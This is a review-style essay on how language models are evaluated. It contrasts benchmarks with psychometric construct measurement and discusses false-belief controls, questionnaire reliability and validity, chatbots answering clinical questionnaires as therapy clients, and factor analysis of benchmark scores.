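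People seem to test AI for different reasons. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) classified more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research culture. Benchmarking papers mostly aimed at comparison. Two smaller groups, construct-oriented and exploratory papers, mostly aimed at understanding. Construct-oriented papers measured hidden abilities, often with tasks adapted from cognitive science. Exploratory papers started from a hypothesis about a system's behavior and used tasks that could rule out other explanations. One examined whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A".

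Benchmarking made up 57% of the papers Burden and colleagues sampled, exploratory work 14% and construct-oriented work 12%. They chose papers partly for variety, so these shares don't show how common each approach is. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both this survey and Wang and colleagues' paper, so the survey is not an independent assessment of the case for constructs.

### Three complaints about benchmarks

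Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks of specific tasks predict poorly, explain little and lack quality control.

The complaint about prediction is that no benchmark can include everything people ask of general-purpose models. Someone may ask for a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play, for example. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, has some about medicine, but Wang and colleagues think these aren't enough to predict how well a general medical assistant would handle everything a doctor might ask. They would instead measure constructs that matter across many tasks, such as spatial reasoning, which helps with finding a route, recognizing a rotated shape and designing an engine.

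Wang and colleagues' evidence that constructs predict well comes mainly from people, such as the finding that cognitive ability and self-esteem help predict students' grades. They also claim that if a system excelled at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, we could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks. That seems too optimistic. Contreras's questionnaire gave very consistent scores for traits such as guardedness, but those scores barely predicted how people would rate the models' behavior. Researchers need to test whether a construct predicts behavior in models, as they did in people.

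A benchmark score doesn't show why a model fails. If a model gets 60% of a set of word problems right, its developers can't tell from the score whether it misreads the problems or does the arithmetic badly. These faults may need different remedies. A construct-oriented test would be designed to measure reading and arithmetic separately.

On quality control, Wang and colleagues point out that scores can change with the prompt and that it is often hard to say what a benchmark measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a later review of 445 language model benchmarks, adds support for the second point, finding widespread gaps that undermine their validity. But these are problems with how well benchmarks are built, and a developer could fix many of them and still use the benchmark only to pick the best model.

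### What connects the ability to the answers?

Psychometricians and benchmark builders may also have different ideas of what measurement is. Federiakin's *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) illustrates this with a table and a ruler. Most psychological testing now follows the causal view, in which the table's length causes the reading on the ruler. In the view Federiakin calls representativism, the reading represents the length.

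This distinction affects how people write tests, though Federiakin admits it sounds like wordplay. To measure mathematical reasoning, a representativist collects problems from every part of mathematics and treats them as a sample of the ability. Adding more problems, and more varied ones, improves the sample. Someone who takes the causal view first defines mathematical reasoning and then writes problems that a model should solve only if it has that ability. The main task is to rule out other causes of a right answer, such as memorization, and adding more problems doesn't help if the model could have memorized those too.

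Both approaches have drawbacks. Mathematical reasoning is useful in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of problems represents all of it. The causal approach depends on a good definition, and researchers may choose different ones. If one defines mathematical ability as addition and subtraction and another as multiplication and division, their tests of it may give different results. The statistical models that psychometricians prefer also need many test-takers, while a company can use a benchmark to track a single model. Federiakin does not think either approach is better in general.

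Benchmark papers rarely discuss any of this. Federiakin infers benchmark builders' philosophy from how they collect questions, and some of them might not recognize it as theirs.

Ye and colleagues use Federiakin's distinction in a longer comparison of psychometrics and benchmarking. These are the differences that matter most here:

| | Psychometric test | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Measure a construct, and show that the test really measures it | Compare models on a task and find the best one |
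| Link between ability and answers | The ability causes the answers | The questions represent the ability |
| Definition of the ability | Clear and detailed | Often vague, and implied by the choice of tasks |
| Questions | Not necessarily many, but each closely related to the construct | Very many, to cover the ability |
| Evidence that the test works | Reliability, validity, and success at predicting and explaining results | Reliability, mostly from the large number of questions |

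The last row seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who doubt that benchmarks are reliable, but the two groups probably have different sources of error in mind. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages out the luck of getting an easy or hard one. If every question comes with the same instructions, though, a model that handles those instructions badly will score lower overall, and adding questions won't reveal the problem.

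### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows what a total score can hide. A researcher gives two models 100 false-belief stories, in which a character believes something untrue. Eighty are standard stories, like the one about Sam and the bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The other 20 are controls, in which a surface cue points to the wrong answer. In one control, the bag is still labeled "chocolate", but Sam packed the popcorn herself.

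| | Standard stories | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 85% |
| Model B | 80 of 80 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 85% |

The models would tie on a leaderboard. But Model A does equally well on both kinds of story, while Model B gets every story right when the label gives the right answer and does badly when it doesn't. Model B seems to rely on the label, and the researcher can see this only by scoring the controls separately.

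Model B is the better choice for someone who needs answers only to standard stories, because it gets all of them right. But someone who concludes from its 85% score that it understands what people believe may mistakenly use it where labels can mislead.

Real models can behave like this too. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories in which a character has a belief about a color. When a story mentioned only one color, a small model could succeed by copying it, and it scored 94%. When the story mentioned two colors, its score fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two at random. The paper also randomized the order of the clauses, which let the researchers check whether a model was just repeating the last color mentioned.

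### From the answers to an explanation

Yax and Palminteri's Bayesian rule shows why a control can be worth so much more than another standard story. With only two possible explanations, it can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | first explanation) / P(result | second explanation)

Suppose a model either tracks beliefs or follows the cue, and the researcher considers these equally likely. The chances of a correct answer, again invented, are:

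| | If it tracks beliefs | If it follows the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Control | 0.85 | 0.20 |

If the model passes a standard story, the odds that it tracks beliefs rise from 1 to 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. That is a probability of 51%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. If the model also passes a control, the odds rise to 1.06 × 0.85 / 0.20, or about 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. The model would have to pass about 25 standard stories in a row to shift the odds as much as that one control.

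Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the results are independent: once we know which strategy the model uses, its result on one story should not help us predict its result on the next. This assumption is risky when the stories are alike. If we apply the rule to Model A's 17 correct and three incorrect controls, the odds in favor of tracking beliefs exceed 300 million to one, which is more certainty than 20 short stories can justify. If the researcher wrote all of them by changing the names and foods in one template, Model A may have learned a trick that works for the template. Twenty near-copies might provide little more evidence than a single control, so it helps to vary the situation as well as the details.

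The calculation also includes only the explanations the researcher thought of. Work by Sahin and colleagues suggests another explanation, that a model may track outdated beliefs with the same general method it uses for outdated photographs and code.

Suppose we add general tracking to the invented example as a third explanation, make all three equally likely at the start, and give general tracking the same chances of success as tracking beliefs. After the model passes a standard story and a control, these two each have a probability of 45%, and following the cue has 10%. The control has made following the cue unlikely, but neither it nor more stories of the same kind can separate the other two explanations, because both predict the same answers. This is one reason to look inside the model, as Sahin and colleagues did.

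People may still disagree about whether a model that uses a general method has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute over these tests to two meanings of "having" an ability. Some researchers want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others want to know whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation, so they can disagree about the same model and both be right.

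Hu and colleagues want tests of theory of mind to focus on the computation behind the behavior. They illustrate this with a test of whether animals recognize themselves in a mirror. The experimenter puts a red dot on the animal's forehead and watches whether it touches its forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for animals.

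But a model's method can be general without being human. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a model that has memorized a huge table of sums with one that has learned an unusual procedure for adding any two numbers. Only the second can add numbers missing from the table, even if no person adds that way. By this reasoning, what matters about the model in Sahin and colleagues' study is how well its method works in new and more complicated situations. The study leaves this open because its stories were simple, with one change of fact in each.

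Researchers need to decide before a test which strategies would count as having the construct. Otherwise two people can agree on everything a model does and still give opposite diagnoses.

### Why a failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student might do well on an exam by cheating, or do badly out of panic despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily apply this distinction to a model's successes, suspecting that the model used shortcuts, but much less often to its failures.

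They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. One is an extra demand in the task. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher could ask it to choose between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" by answering 1 or 2, or could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results because the model doesn't have to judge grammar explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example for theory of mind. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the format a false-belief test requires, yet still assign the higher probability to the right ending.

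Another obstacle is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a question repeatedly before answering. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few rounds the model favored "jars", but after more rounds it correctly favored "glow sticks". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher who restricts this step may underestimate them.

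The remaining obstacle is interference inside the network. A small network can learn a general method for a type of arithmetic while it still has memorized answers to particular sums. These memorized answers can cause it to get new problems wrong until further training removes them.

Listing possible obstacles is easy, and it takes an experiment to show that one of them caused a failure. Pi and colleagues did this when they altered the transparent-container story step by step. These are their results for a 2023 version of GPT-4:

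| Change to the story | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| The character also looks at the container | 40% |
| The character looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| The character looks at the container and recognizes what the label says | 27% |

GPT-4 mostly needed the story to say that the character recognized the contents. The word "transparent" was apparently not the problem. Adding a sentence about recognizing something was not enough, because GPT-4 did poorly when the character recognized only the label. GPT-3.5 improved much less, reaching 54%, so the same wrong answer may have had further causes in that model.

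The implications of this result for theory of mind are less clear. GPT-4 may have lacked only some common sense about containers, but understanding how seeing leads to knowing is arguably part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models did more than match patterns but fell short of robust, humanlike theory of mind.

Harder controls can make this problem worse. To find failures in a better model, researchers may write longer stories with more characters and stranger objects, but these also test memory or knowledge of physics. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on altered false-belief stories, although in that study the models did even worse. They recommend testing people on the same items rather than assuming that everyone would get them right.

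The wording of a control can also mislead. For example, a story might say that the bag is transparent but add that Sam can't smell or taste the popcorn. Readers may wonder why the writer mentioned something so obvious and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label.

Newer models handle most of the altered stories, but their remaining errors raise the same question. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Claude got an altered story about a moved flower wrong, and the summary of its reasoning called the story a "classic false belief task". Claude seems to have recognized a familiar type of story and missed the change, but the paper argues that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, so the failure may have more to do with visualization than with beliefs. The quoted summary fits both explanations. Researchers could try to separate them by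 describing the scene more fully and checking whether the error disappears.

If researchers can blame every failure on the format, length or wording of a problem, no result could count against the claim that the model has the ability. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter and sets a condition that a model must meet across a whole family of related problems. Even strong models did not meet it for a family of ordering problems, although they did reasonably well up to a certain level of complexity. The paper warns that a higher score may mean only that a model can handle somewhat harder problems than before, not that it has mastered the family.

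People also lose track of long problems, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. A model that fails at high complexity can't solve all the problems in the family, but it may still have a sound method that it can't carry through. The paper acknowledges that its scores alone don't show which stage of reasoning failed. As with the transparent container, researchers could test this by giving the model more room to reason or help with one step.

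### Different meanings of "diagnostic"

Researchers use the word "diagnostic" in several senses, which adds some confusion. In AI research, a diagnostic dataset is usually a set of questions for exposing shortcuts. Hagendorff and colleagues see such datasets as close to their own approach. The 20 controls in the invented example would be a diagnostic dataset. They can show that Model B relies on labels, but success on them doesn't show how Model A gets its answers.

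"Diagnostic" can also describe a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin write that "a benchmark is not a psychological assessment", because a benchmark typically produces a ranking, while an assessment should produce a profile. A profile such as their Machine Mindprint might show that one model is more accurate than another but gives in more easily to pressure. This helps someone choose between them, but it doesn't explain why the models differ.

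In medicine and clinical psychology, a diagnosis names a condition, such as depression. Some researchers have given models questionnaires for anxiety and other clinical conditions. Hagendorff and colleagues note that the results can change with the prompt, so a high score may reflect the preceding text more than any lasting feature of the model. Even a stable score wouldn't justify a clinical label, because a diagnosis in people normally involves distress or difficulty in daily life.

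A diagnostic dataset or a profile can provide evidence about what produced a model's answers, but a diagnosis in machine psychology's sense also requires comparing the possible explanations.

### How sharp is the difference?

Many people who build benchmarks also want to know about constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that people want reliable estimates of what models can do, and that a benchmark is only a means to that end. When a company reports a model's score on a mathematics benchmark, it usually hopes readers will infer something about the model's general mathematical ability.

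Some benchmarks also test explanations directly. Hu and colleagues recommend AGENT, a benchmark based on a theory of how people infer others' goals. A system might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then be tested on scenes in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. It should do well if it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, but badly if it has learned only about bridges and pits. AGENT has standard tasks and scores like any other benchmark, but a failure on the new scenes is also evidence about what the system learned.

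Conversely, people can use a diagnostic method to rank models. Federiakin used psychometric modeling to estimate the ability behind models' scores on the Hugging Face Leaderboard, a popular public ranking, then ranked the models by that ability. Anyone could likewise rank models by their scores on a set of controls.

The controls can gradually stop working once a set of test stories becomes well known, because a company may train its model on those very stories. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a failure. They compare it to a model that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds an entry whenever it gets one wrong. The model makes fewer mistakes over time without learning to multiply. They suggest testing openly available models, which stay the same after release, because a company can keep updating a model that people use only through its service.

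The same tasks can be used to diagnose a construct or to benchmark performance. *CogToM* (2026) is a benchmark of theory of mind that includes the classic false-belief tasks from developmental psychology. Burden and colleagues found that exploratory studies and benchmarks both tend to report observed performance and differ mainly in their aim. Some work combines approaches. For example, CogBench uses psychology experiments to measure several constructs in language models and also tests hypotheses, such as whether training on human feedback makes models behave more like people.

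A different aim therefore doesn't guarantee a different method. A psychologist may want to understand a model but give it only one questionnaire and report the average, which can't show what produced the answers. If a benchmark includes matched controls and its builder publishes the results for each question, other researchers could use the data to test an explanation, even if the builder cares only about ranking.

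*CogBattery* (2026) has such data for 54 language models, which averaged 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief stories, in which the character's belief is correct. People got about 98% on both. These figures could go into a ranking, but they are also evidence against one explanation of the models' results as a group, that they had learned only that characters in such stories are always mistaken. A model using that shortcut should fail the true-belief stories, and the models did better on those. The result for any single model is less certain, because the number of models that answered all 14 main questions correctly ranged from 16 to 34 depending on how the researchers presented the stories.

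## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a model?

A diagnosis depends on the quality of the test, and Wang and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that tests made for people work on language models.

A model's answers to a test can be sensitive to the prompt. Someone who is easily upset will usually say so whether the statement comes first or last in a questionnaire, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which changes as minor as reversing the order of the questions substantially altered a language model's answers. Such answers may depend more on patterns in the training data than on any lasting trait.

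A sign of a construct in people may not be a sign of it in a model. Psychologists treat quick thinking as one indicator of intelligence. Small language models usually respond faster than large ones, but this doesn't make them more intelligent. A test that gave extra points for speed, as some intelligence tests do, would overstate the intelligence of small models relative to large ones.

Psychometricians can look for this kind of problem in single items by checking for "differential item functioning". They compare test-takers from two groups who have the same level of the construct, θ. If an item works equally well in both groups, these test-takers should be equally likely to get it right:

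P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, model)

Suppose a test of verbal ability includes a question about how many letters are in a long word. Models may get this wrong more often than people with the same verbal ability, because models process tokens, not letters. Wang and colleagues suggest using the method to compare people with AI systems. It could find a few unfair items in an otherwise good test, but it is little help if the whole test measures something different in models, because researchers estimate θ from the rest of the test.

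### What counts as one person?

A psychologist with 500 completed questionnaires knows whether they came from 500 people or from one person answering 500 times. Wang and colleagues point out that when a language model fills in the questionnaires, it is unclear how many respondents there are. A model can play many roles, so a new persona in the prompt might count as a new person. It is also unclear whether a model is still the same person after further training, or whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to one population.

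Wang and colleagues suggest looking at how much a model's scores vary. People differ from each other much more than one person differs from day to day. If the scores vary little, researchers could treat them as repeated answers from one person, and if they vary a lot, as answers from a population. Researchers could use human data to judge how much variation counts as a lot.

An awkward consequence of this rule is that a researcher can turn a model from one person into a population just by writing personas into the prompt. For example, a model might take an extraversion test 50 times and always score between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5. If the researcher then added 50 different personas to the prompt, the scores could range from 1.5 to 4.8. Wang and colleagues say that their approach needs more research.

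Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, doubt that a model qualifies as an individual, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people and may contradict itself from one prompt to the next. But it doesn't consistently behave like a population either. They cite a 2023 study by Park and colleagues in which a model's answers to some questions varied much as people's do, while it answered others the same way every time.

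### Seven requirements for a test

Löhn and colleagues also drew up seven requirements for testing language models, based on professional standards for testing people. They then checked 25 studies that appeared between June 2022 and September 2023 against these requirements.

| Requirement | What it means for a model | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scores stay stable across repeated runs and rewordings | Many tried different wordings or answer orders, with mixed results |
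| Validity | Evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct | Most gave no such evidence |
| Suitability | The model can handle the format of the questions and answers | This was the requirement that researchers addressed most often |
| Unseen material | The training data do not contain the test | Nine changed the test or wrote new items, and one of them showed that the changed items still worked |
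| Validity for every model | The test works for each model in a comparison | Ten compared models, and one of them examined this thoroughly |
| Valid translations | The test works in each language used | Two used more than one language, and one of them used validated translations |
| Transparency | Other researchers can repeat the test exactly | Two fully met this requirement |

None of the 25 studies gave evidence of meeting all seven, even though Löhn and colleagues accepted any evidence at all. But some of the studies, including Ullman's with altered popcorn stories, were experiments that challenged an existing test, and a researcher can show that a test is misleading without having a valid replacement. The review also describes an early period, when most studies looked only at OpenAI's GPT models.

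Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. A researcher who rewrites a questionnaire so that a model won't recognize it can no longer rely on the evidence for the original wording. One of the 25 studies, by Coda-Forno and colleagues, dealt with this by giving models an anxiety questionnaire in both its original and reworded forms. The answers correlated, and the final scores did not differ significantly.

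Researchers can also make a test look reliable by removing the randomness from a model's answers. Löhn and colleagues note that this can produce perfect agreement between runs, but that those runs show only a small part of what the model might write for its users.

### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and three colleagues checked the reliability and validity of three well-established questionnaires when given to language models. They tested 17 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, several sizes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and CENTAUR. They also compared each questionnaire with a task that someone might ask a chatbot to do.

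| Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | How far the choice of words followed gender stereotypes |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighborhoods to a white or Black person who is moving | How much better off the neighborhoods recommended to white users were |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work | How often the advice supported values such as fairness and respect for authority |

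To test reliability, they first reworded the questionnaire items. They also had 144 Americans answer both wordings, and most of the models were about as consistent as the people. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon also made little difference, with most models keeping at least 75% of their answers.

Reversing the answer options, so that "strongly agree" came first, changed more answers than changing the punctuation did. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% on that questionnaire but only 62% on the one about morality. Some of these answers probably changed by chance, because the models ran at their default temperatures, but that was also true when the researchers changed the punctuation. Jung and colleagues judged the tests moderately reliable overall.

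Scores on different questionnaires were related roughly as research on people would predict. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). Models that valued authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). However, none of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only 17 models a correlation has to be almost 0.5 in either direction to pass the usual two-sided test.

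Jung and colleagues found that questionnaire scores were a poor guide to models' behavior, with a weakly positive or negative correlation for all three constructs. The correlation was negative for racism and sexism, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show the most bias in the task. Larger models in a family often had lower racism scores than smaller ones but made more unequal housing recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness.

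The tasks are imperfect measures too. For the letters, Jung and colleagues counted words from five lists and compared the odds of finding them in letters for women and for men. For stereotypically female words, the calculation was:

odds = words on the list / all other words

odds ratio = odds in letters for women / odds in letters for men

If 30 of every 1,000 words in the women's letters are on the list and 20 of every 1,000 in the men's, the ratio is (30/970) / (20/980), or about 1.5. Anything above 1 counts as stereotyped. But one list of female-typed words includes "her" and "him" and leaves out "his". In English, "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so letters about women could get a higher count because of grammar alone. This would raise every model's score, and it could change their ranking if some models use more pronouns than others. The housing task doesn't have this problem,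 and its result was also negative.

Jung and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the mismatch. It may lead a model to reject an obviously sensitive statement such as "Women are too easily offended", whereas a request for a reference letter isn't obviously sensitive. Safety training could also explain the link between the sexism and racism scores, because both questionnaires may partly measure how firmly a model rejects offensive statements. If so, the expected correlations between questionnaires are weak evidence that either one measures prejudice.

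### A more favorable verdict

Li and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*, the study in which four models answered a survey about Amazon's product recommendations. They collected 500 sets of answers from each model and compared them with answers from 248 Amazon customers. The survey measured how useful and easy to use people find the recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon.

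Li and colleagues checked four kinds of validity. Convergent validity requires statements about the same construct to get similar answers. Every model passed except Llama 2, whose answers about buying from Amazon were not very consistent with one another. Discriminant validity requires each construct to be distinct, so its tie to its own statements should be stronger than its correlation with any other construct. GPT-4o passed clearly, with a weakest tie of 0.88 and a highest correlation of 0.62. The figures for people were 0.82 and 0.75, and the other models also passed.

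For predictive and external validity, Li and colleagues fitted this equation to each set of answers:

intention to buy = a × usefulness + b × ease of use + error

Predictive validity was the share of the differences in intention that the equation explained. External validity required a and b to agree with the results for people.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
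| Differences in intention explained | 59.9% | 44.3% | 18.4% | 37.3% | 19.7% |
| Effect of usefulness (a) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Effect of ease of use (b) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Li and colleagues counted external validity as a success because the effects of ease of use and usefulness were both positive and statistically significant in every model. But for people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, while for all four models, usefulness mattered more. A company that used these models to decide what to improve about its recommendations would probably pick the wrong thing.

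"Predictive validity" also overstates the result in the table's first row. Li and colleagues used a model's answers to one part of a questionnaire to predict its answers to another part. The model had all its earlier answers in the prompt, so it could make the later ones fit. Nobody checked whether the answers predicted anything the models did outside the survey.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models' answers to questionnaires relate to one another roughly as theory predicts. Jung and colleagues also compared the answers with behavior, and the tests failed that comparison. They treated each model as one individual, whereas Li and colleagues treated each model as 500 survey respondents.

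### Personality tests and personas

Some personality tests have done better. According to Jung and colleagues, a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues found high reliability and validity for a personality test in eight of 18 models. Results were best for larger models with instruction training. Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the test scores with the personality that a separate, validated tool inferred from the models' writing. Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and considered this one the most comprehensive on validity.

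Serapio-García and colleagues put descriptions of different personas in the prompts to get a varied sample. Jung and colleagues object that the results could depend on which personas the researchers chose. It is also unclear what such a test measures. If a description leads a model both to answer like an extravert and to write like one, the questionnaire may be a good measure of the character the model is playing. A company that wants a cheerful assistant could use the questionnaire to check whether its instructions worked.

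That is different from comparing how extraverted two models are when neither has a persona. A questionnaire could do the first well and the second badly, so the results of Serapio-García and colleagues don't contradict those of Jung and colleagues, who compared models without personas.

Factor analysis has given less encouraging results. People tend to answer statements about being talkative and being outgoing similarly, so psychologists can combine them into one extraversion score. Jung and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues, in which models' answers to personality tests formed arbitrary groups that did not match the human ones. If a model doesn't answer the statements in a similar way, their average has no clear meaning.

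### Chatbots as therapy clients

Clinical questionnaires are the hardest to justify, because they ask about suffering and about bodies and lives that models don't have. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, then gave them these questionnaires. They revised the paper in July 2026, adding experiments to find out what produced the answers.

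In the original study, Khadangi and colleagues played the therapist and used a published list of questions for clients about topics such as early life, relationships and failure. They told the chatbots that they would be "safe, supported and heard". According to The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), the sessions ran over four weeks, with breaks of hours or days. The chatbots then filled in more than 20 questionnaires on anxiety, autism, dissociation, personality and other subjects. The researchers adapted questions that assumed a human body or family, and replaced phrases like "over the past week" with "over your recent interactions with users".

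The chatbots told stories about their training. Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once", and described the people who later corrected it as strict parents. Grok talked about invisible walls, and ChatGPT talked about shame over its mistakes. The researchers also tried to include Claude, but it kept declining to play the client and said that it had no feelings.

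Many of the scores would worry a doctor if they came from a person. On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of the mild, moderate and severe ranges. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 when given one question at a time and 19 when given the whole questionnaire at once. ChatGPT in Extended Thinking mode scored 12 with single questions but 0 with the whole questionnaire. Khadangi and colleagues think ChatGPT's scores fell because it recognized the test.

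Other results show how poorly these tests fit a chatbot. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 22 out of 30 on a scale for postnatal depression, where a score of 10 can indicate depression. All three chatbots also had fairly low neuroticism scores on a Big Five inventory. Neuroticism includes a tendency to worry, so in people a low score rarely goes with severe anxiety. Khadangi and colleagues say that none of the scores is a diagnosis, and they don't claim that the chatbots suffer.

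#### A role or a stable pattern?

The chatbots may simply have continued the role set by the prompt. Their training text includes therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and clinical questionnaires, which give them plenty of material for writing like a therapy client. Khadangi and colleagues accept that this explains how a chatbot can sound distressed, but doubt that it explains why the same few themes keep returning.

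The researchers ran 525 new sessions to test this, and counted themes such as training, constraints, evaluation and shame in the answers. If each answer merely built on the ones before it, the themes should fade when every question starts a new conversation. They hardly faded, and the difference of 0.13 standard deviations was too small to distinguish from zero. The themes also persisted when the researchers contradicted a chatbot's story, although the correction mentioned training and punishment, which may have prompted the chatbot to keep mentioning them. When the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review, about half the answers still mentioned training explicitly.

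Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots have an "alignment conflict schema", a stable pattern of describing themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint. In their view, the therapist's manner mainly decides whether this comes out as confession or as technical description. Their last experiment tested the therapist's manner directly, with 25 sessions of each kind:

| How the interviewer behaved | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
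|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Reflected and reframed each answer, as in cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declined to engage emotionally | 0 | 0% |

The chatbots recognized the GAD-7 in every session, so recognition doesn't explain the differences. (In one session of the last kind, the chatbot named the test but refused to answer it.)

These results favor the role explanation for the anxiety scores. The scores disappeared when the interviewer stopped being warm, so they reflect the conversation more than the model. An anxious person might admit less to a cold interviewer, but a group of severely anxious people would be unlikely to average zero.

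The stable part of the pattern is easier to explain. In neutral interviews, the answers contained an average of 2.54 technical themes, such as training and constraints, and only 0.40 emotional ones. Chatbots do go through training and evaluation, and they have limits on what they may say. A chatbot asked about its past or its performance has little else to talk about, so an accurate self-description would contain many of the same themes.

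As a useful next experiment, Khadangi and colleagues propose telling a chatbot that it is a different model. If ChatGPT produced Gemini's darker story whenever the prompt called it Gemini, the story would depend on the name, like the "self-love" in Banaji's research.

Claude's refusal doesn't settle whether it has anything like distress, because developers can train a model to deny feelings as well as to describe them. To support a clinical reading, researchers would need to show that the scores are related to something else the model does. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried this by checking whether their anxiety results were related to performance on cognitive tasks. Löhn and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the comparison test for language models either. The anxiety questionnaire was acceptably reliable in only six of the 12 models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested.

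The stories could still affect the people who read them. In *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, Dolan (2026) emphasizes the risk to users who turn to chatbots for mental health support. Khadangi and colleagues worry that such users may come to see a chatbot as a fellow sufferer, or find their own feelings of worthlessness echoed in its replies. Their study had no human participants, so it can't show how often this happens. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous told The Week that chatbots have biases that can shift with use, whether or not the answers reveal anything intrinsic to the models.

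Khadangi and colleagues want developers to test mental health chatbots in long, warm conversations as well as neutral ones, because a neutral interview would have missed almost all of the distressed language.

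## Can benchmarks be rebuilt so that they diagnose?

Some researchers start from benchmarks, which already suit models, instead of adapting questionnaires written for people. Thousands of models have benchmark scores, and patterns in those scores may show which abilities account for them.

### Finding abilities in a table of scores

Factor analysis starts from correlations. Suppose researchers give many models two mathematics tests and two reading tests. If a model's score on one mathematics test predicts its score on the other well but its reading scores poorly, the researchers need two underlying variables, or factors, to explain the results. If all four scores rise and fall together, one factor may be enough.

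With one factor, each score has two parts:

score = loading × factor + error

The loading is how strongly a test depends on the factor, and the error covers anything specific to that test, such as confusing instructions. When scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. Researchers then name the factors themselves by looking at which tests have high loadings.

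Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to 29 models' results on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these explained 82% of the differences in the models' scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modeling, a trade-off that a single overall score would have hidden.

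The factors' names fit only roughly. Two tests of deductive reasoning had weak loadings on the reasoning factor, while a test of social bias had one of the strongest. The reasoning factor was also heavily influenced by two versions of the same OpenAI model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next-highest model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as they expected with so few language models, but a second method that works better with small samples also produced three factors.

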